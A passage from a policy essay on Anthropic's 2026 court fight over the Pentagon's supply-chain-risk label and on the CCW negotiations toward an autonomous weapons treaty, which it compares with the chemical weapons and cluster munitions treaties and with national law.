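The courts have so far split, because the Pentagon used two different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment" (quoted from CNN in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

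Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the appeal judges' reasoning. The 2018 procurement law behind the second designation covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and that its good intentions are irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at sabotage and deception. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

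This history gives Google's defence some support. No law obliged Anthropic to keep its two limits, and it kept them despite serious consequences, so a company can maintain restraint without a statute or a treaty. The campaign can point to those consequences. The government punished Anthropic for limiting uses that the government said it did not want, and two months later Google signed an agreement with softer limits. No source shows that the threat of a similar label influenced Google, but every company that negotiates with the Pentagon now knows that the threat exists. The eight agreements of 1 May also show that Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon short of AI.

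The case is awkward in one respect for the campaign, which wants governments to pass laws to deal with unreliable companies. Here a government used the law to punish a company for keeping to limits close to the campaign's own.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, when Krumins and Ligon (2026) updated their summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. If the judges adopt Henderson's reading,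 a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms may lose the contract but should be safe from this label. If the September ruling stands, the company could also lose its sales to other defence contractors.

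## Whether a treaty would bind companies, and whether one is in reach

Anthropic's case depends on one country's law. Stop Killer Robots also wants governments to bind each other through a treaty on autonomous weapons. Google could not sign such a treaty because only states can join, so the campaign's argument depends on what those states would then require of companies.

### How a treaty reaches a company

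A state that joins a weapons treaty promises to make its law comply. It can make developing or selling the banned weapon a crime, forbid its army to buy it, and refuse to license its export. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons works from a similar premise, writing in its December 2025 draft that humanitarian law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines" (CCW GGE, 2025). That list does not include companies. Their engineers and managers are individuals, but a prosecutor would normally need a national statute to charge them with building a forbidden weapon.

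The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best example of such statutes working. Almost every state has joined, and each member must punish people on its territory, and its own citizens abroad, for doing what the treaty forbids. Congress passed the American statute in 1998. Companies that handle certain chemicals above set amounts must also declare them, and inspectors from the treaty's organisation in The Hague visit private plants to check.

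That treaty also deals with a problem Google raised in its defence, that a general-purpose technology has no single purpose to forbid. Chlorine, for example, can be used to purify water or to kill people. The treaty defines a chemical weapon partly by intent. A toxic chemical counts as one unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. States could write a similar rule for AI. Enforcing it would be much harder, because inspectors can measure what is in a tank but have no comparable way to see how a military is using a language model on a classified network. Even for chemicals, the American statute lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

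The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record with industry than with governments. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area, is a closer match for a treaty that the main military powers refuse to join. States negotiated the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW and adopted it in 2008 without the United States or Russia. Textron, the last US producer, still announced in August 2016 that it would stop making its cluster bomb. It told investors that sales depended on foreign customers and that the political climate had made it difficult to get government approvals. The White House had halted transfers to Saudi Arabia that May, after reports of civilian harm in Yemen.

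The treaty contributed to Textron's decision but probably wasn't the only cause. It had closed about a hundred countries to the product and helped give it a bad reputation, and then the US government blocked an important sale. The treaty affected the American army much less. The United States kept its stockpile and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty.

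### What the treaty would leave out

Even a treaty that every state joined and enforced would cover less than the pledge Google deleted. The 2018 pledge covered weapons in general and some surveillance. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft elements concern systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention. Software that suggests a target to an officer falls outside that scope.

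The table below shows whether each set of rules would stop Google from selling three products to the Pentagon. Nobody has written the treaty yet, so the table is an illustration based on a treaty that would keep the draft's scope and add the ban the campaign wants on autonomous weapons that target people.

| Product | 2018 pledge | 2025 principles | Treaty, US inside | Treaty, US outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
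| Voice control for a swarm of attack drones | Probably | Only if Google's own review rejects it | Yes, if the drones choose human targets themselves | No, except for work in member states |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Arguable | Only if Google's own review rejects it | No | No |
| A mass surveillance system | Yes, if it violates accepted norms | Only if Google's own review rejects it | No | No |

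The drone swarm is the only one of the three products that the treaty might stop. But if an operator picks each target and the swarm just flies there, the drones are not autonomous weapons under the draft. Google would also be supplying the controls and someone else the drones, so the treaty would need a clause against assisting with a banned weapon, like the one in the cluster munitions convention.

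The treaty would not cover target-ranking software such as Lavender. Under the old pledge, Google's managers would at least have had to argue about whether such software "directly" facilitated injury. The treaty talks don't cover surveillance either. A treaty would therefore restore the protection Google removed for only one of the three products, though the campaign's February 2025 page could be read to mean that it would restore all of it. However, Google could not drop a treaty on its own, as it did its pledge.

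### The talks of 2026

By 2026, states had a text to work from. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's research arm, traces its development. In 2023, CCW members told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair then revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states agreed.

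Stop Killer Robots' August paper, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), set out what the campaign wanted from the CCW's review conference that November. It called on states to agree to negotiate a protocol, a treaty attached to the CCW, and to finish within a year. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not include. The campaign worried that talk of complying with existing law was crowding out discussion of meaningful human control. It counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument.

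The expert group finished its work in early September. *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (Burkhalter, 2026) reported that the CCW's 128 members had agreed on a definition and some basic principles. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable that would end in 2028.

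On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, rightly took the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls. But the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be "legally binding", which may be why more states voted for it than the campaign counts as supporters of a treaty. A General Assembly vote also can't oblige the CCW to act.

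### Why the United States and Russia object

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), a Newsweek article, summarises the American case against a treaty, which is set out in a working paper of 4 November. The United States argues that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, that nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate, and that they can reduce the risk to civilians when used properly. It prefers non-binding rules because states can adopt and update them faster, and because a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it.

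The point about speed is hard to take seriously because the government making it asked for five more years to write the non-binding version. The complaint about separate regimes applies to every treaty, including the one on chemical weapons. The claim about civilians is more serious, because a weapon that recognises a tank and ignores a bus could well do less harm than an unguided shell. The campaign's warnings about misidentification do not show that every autonomous weapon is worse than the weapon it replaces.

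The Red Cross has an objection that doesn't depend on error rates. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds opposes letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies, and told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that "that's not something that you can fix with better technology". Someone who agrees with her will want to ban autonomous weapons that target people however accurate they become, while those who care only about the number of civilian deaths should want to see test results first.

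Russia also argues that no new law is needed. Its Foreign Ministry says existing law applies fully and "does not need to be modernized or adapted", and it opposes "artificial prohibitions". It denies that appeals to humanity, public conscience or human rights law are enough to justify banning a type of weapon. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) adds that Russia defends the CCW, where it can block any decision, as the only legitimate place for the discussion.

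### What the November conference agreed

Russia used that power on the opening day, Monday 16 November, when it objected to the agenda. The same day, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports. By mid-week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporting states at 98.

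Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed in the closed-door sessions. Schialer's plan to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had clear majority support at the start of the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, a term nobody could fully explain. It became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text on screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they had been removed by 3:30.

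States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, but left its legal status open. Løvold points out that the United States and Russia can each still veto any binding result. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but the consensus requirement supports the point about vetoes.

The campaign called this a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a legally binding instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Before the conference it had been harsher, writing that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or for no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". States then adopted what can fairly be described as such a mandate.

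The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, was more hopeful. He told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which permitted weapons states can regulate. A protocol remains possible under the new mandate, since "an instrument" can be binding. But the United States and Russia would have to accept within two years what they refused in November, and neither has signaled that it will.

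### The routes left

The simplest course is to continue the talks, which resume in 2027. The majority can use them to improve the text even if it never wins the argument about legal status. A detailed text would also be useful in another forum.

A bolder option is Article 8 of the CCW, which the campaign recommended in its August paper in case consensus failed. Any member can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN secretary-general, who asks the others whether to hold a conference. If a majority of members (65 of 128) agrees, he must convene one, and all states may take part. By the campaign's count, 66 members had already said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text.

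That is a margin of one, and it may not hold. It is easier for a government to tell a meeting that a text is a good basis for talks than to sign a letter that forces a conference on the United States. Nervous governments can also cite the November mandate as a respectable reason to wait until 2028.

Even if the conference were held, states could still dispute how it should adopt a protocol. Under Article 8, it does so "in the same manner as this Convention", with the full participation of all states present. States adopted the CCW by consensus in 1980, so Russia could attend and claim a veto there too. Supporters could reply that the treaty's text does not require consensus, and that the general law of treaties lets a conference adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless it decides otherwise. The conference would probably have to settle this in its rules of procedure before it discussed any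 weapons. An adopted protocol would take effect six months after 20 states accepted it, and only for states that had accepted it.

The remaining route is to negotiate outside the CCW. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which seems to mean the UN General Assembly. There is a precedent from 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty and the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote within days. Supporters of a landmine ban, and later of the cluster munitions convention, set up their own negotiations and each had a treaty within about two years.

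After an earlier failed round in Geneva, Amnesty International UK also called on committed states to lead "an external process" like those two, but no such process produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. The resolution that won 163 votes in October asked the CCW to negotiate, so those votes are weaker support for leaving the CCW than they appear. Political conditions have also worsened. Several European countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty over the threat from Russia, and governments that want landmines again may be reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

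### National law, and a treaty without the great powers

A country can pass its own law without waiting for a treaty. An American statute would directly bind the Pentagon, which is Google's customer, and Congress could extend it to target ranking and surveillance, which the treaty would leave out. If Google's existing agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose", the contract would no longer allow any use that Congress made unlawful, and Google wouldn't have to renegotiate it.

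National law could do more to constrain Google than the treaty could, but at present it does little. The Senate's 2026 defence bill includes limits on military AI. They will bind the Pentagon only if the House accepts them and the president signs the final act, and a later Congress could repeal them. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it, as Google rewrote its principles. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

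The United States would probably stay out of a treaty. The Pentagon is Google's largest military customer, so a treaty that doesn't bind the Pentagon might change little for Google.

Supporters can point to Textron, which stopped making cluster bombs after a treaty helped to stigmatise them, even though the United States never joined that treaty. The comparison somewhat overstates a treaty's likely effect on Google, because Textron needed foreign buyers and lost them, whereas the Pentagon wants Google's AI and can pay for it. Google may be more exposed to stigma in other ways, because it sells to the public all over the world and depends on engineers who can work elsewhere. Stigma would have to work through those customers and engineers, and there is little sign of that yet, even after the resignations of 2026.

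Countries that join a treaty can restrict what companies do on their territory, whoever the customer is. Britain's law on cluster munitions makes it a crime to help anyone produce them, and it covers British citizens and companies acting abroad. If Britain joined a treaty on autonomous weapons and passed a similar law, a researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters who knowingly adapted a model for a banned American weapon could be prosecuted. Google could move the work to California and give it to staff who aren't British, though that would take time and people. Selling the Pentagon general access to Gemini would probably remain legal, because a prosecutor would have to show that someone in London knew what the model was for.
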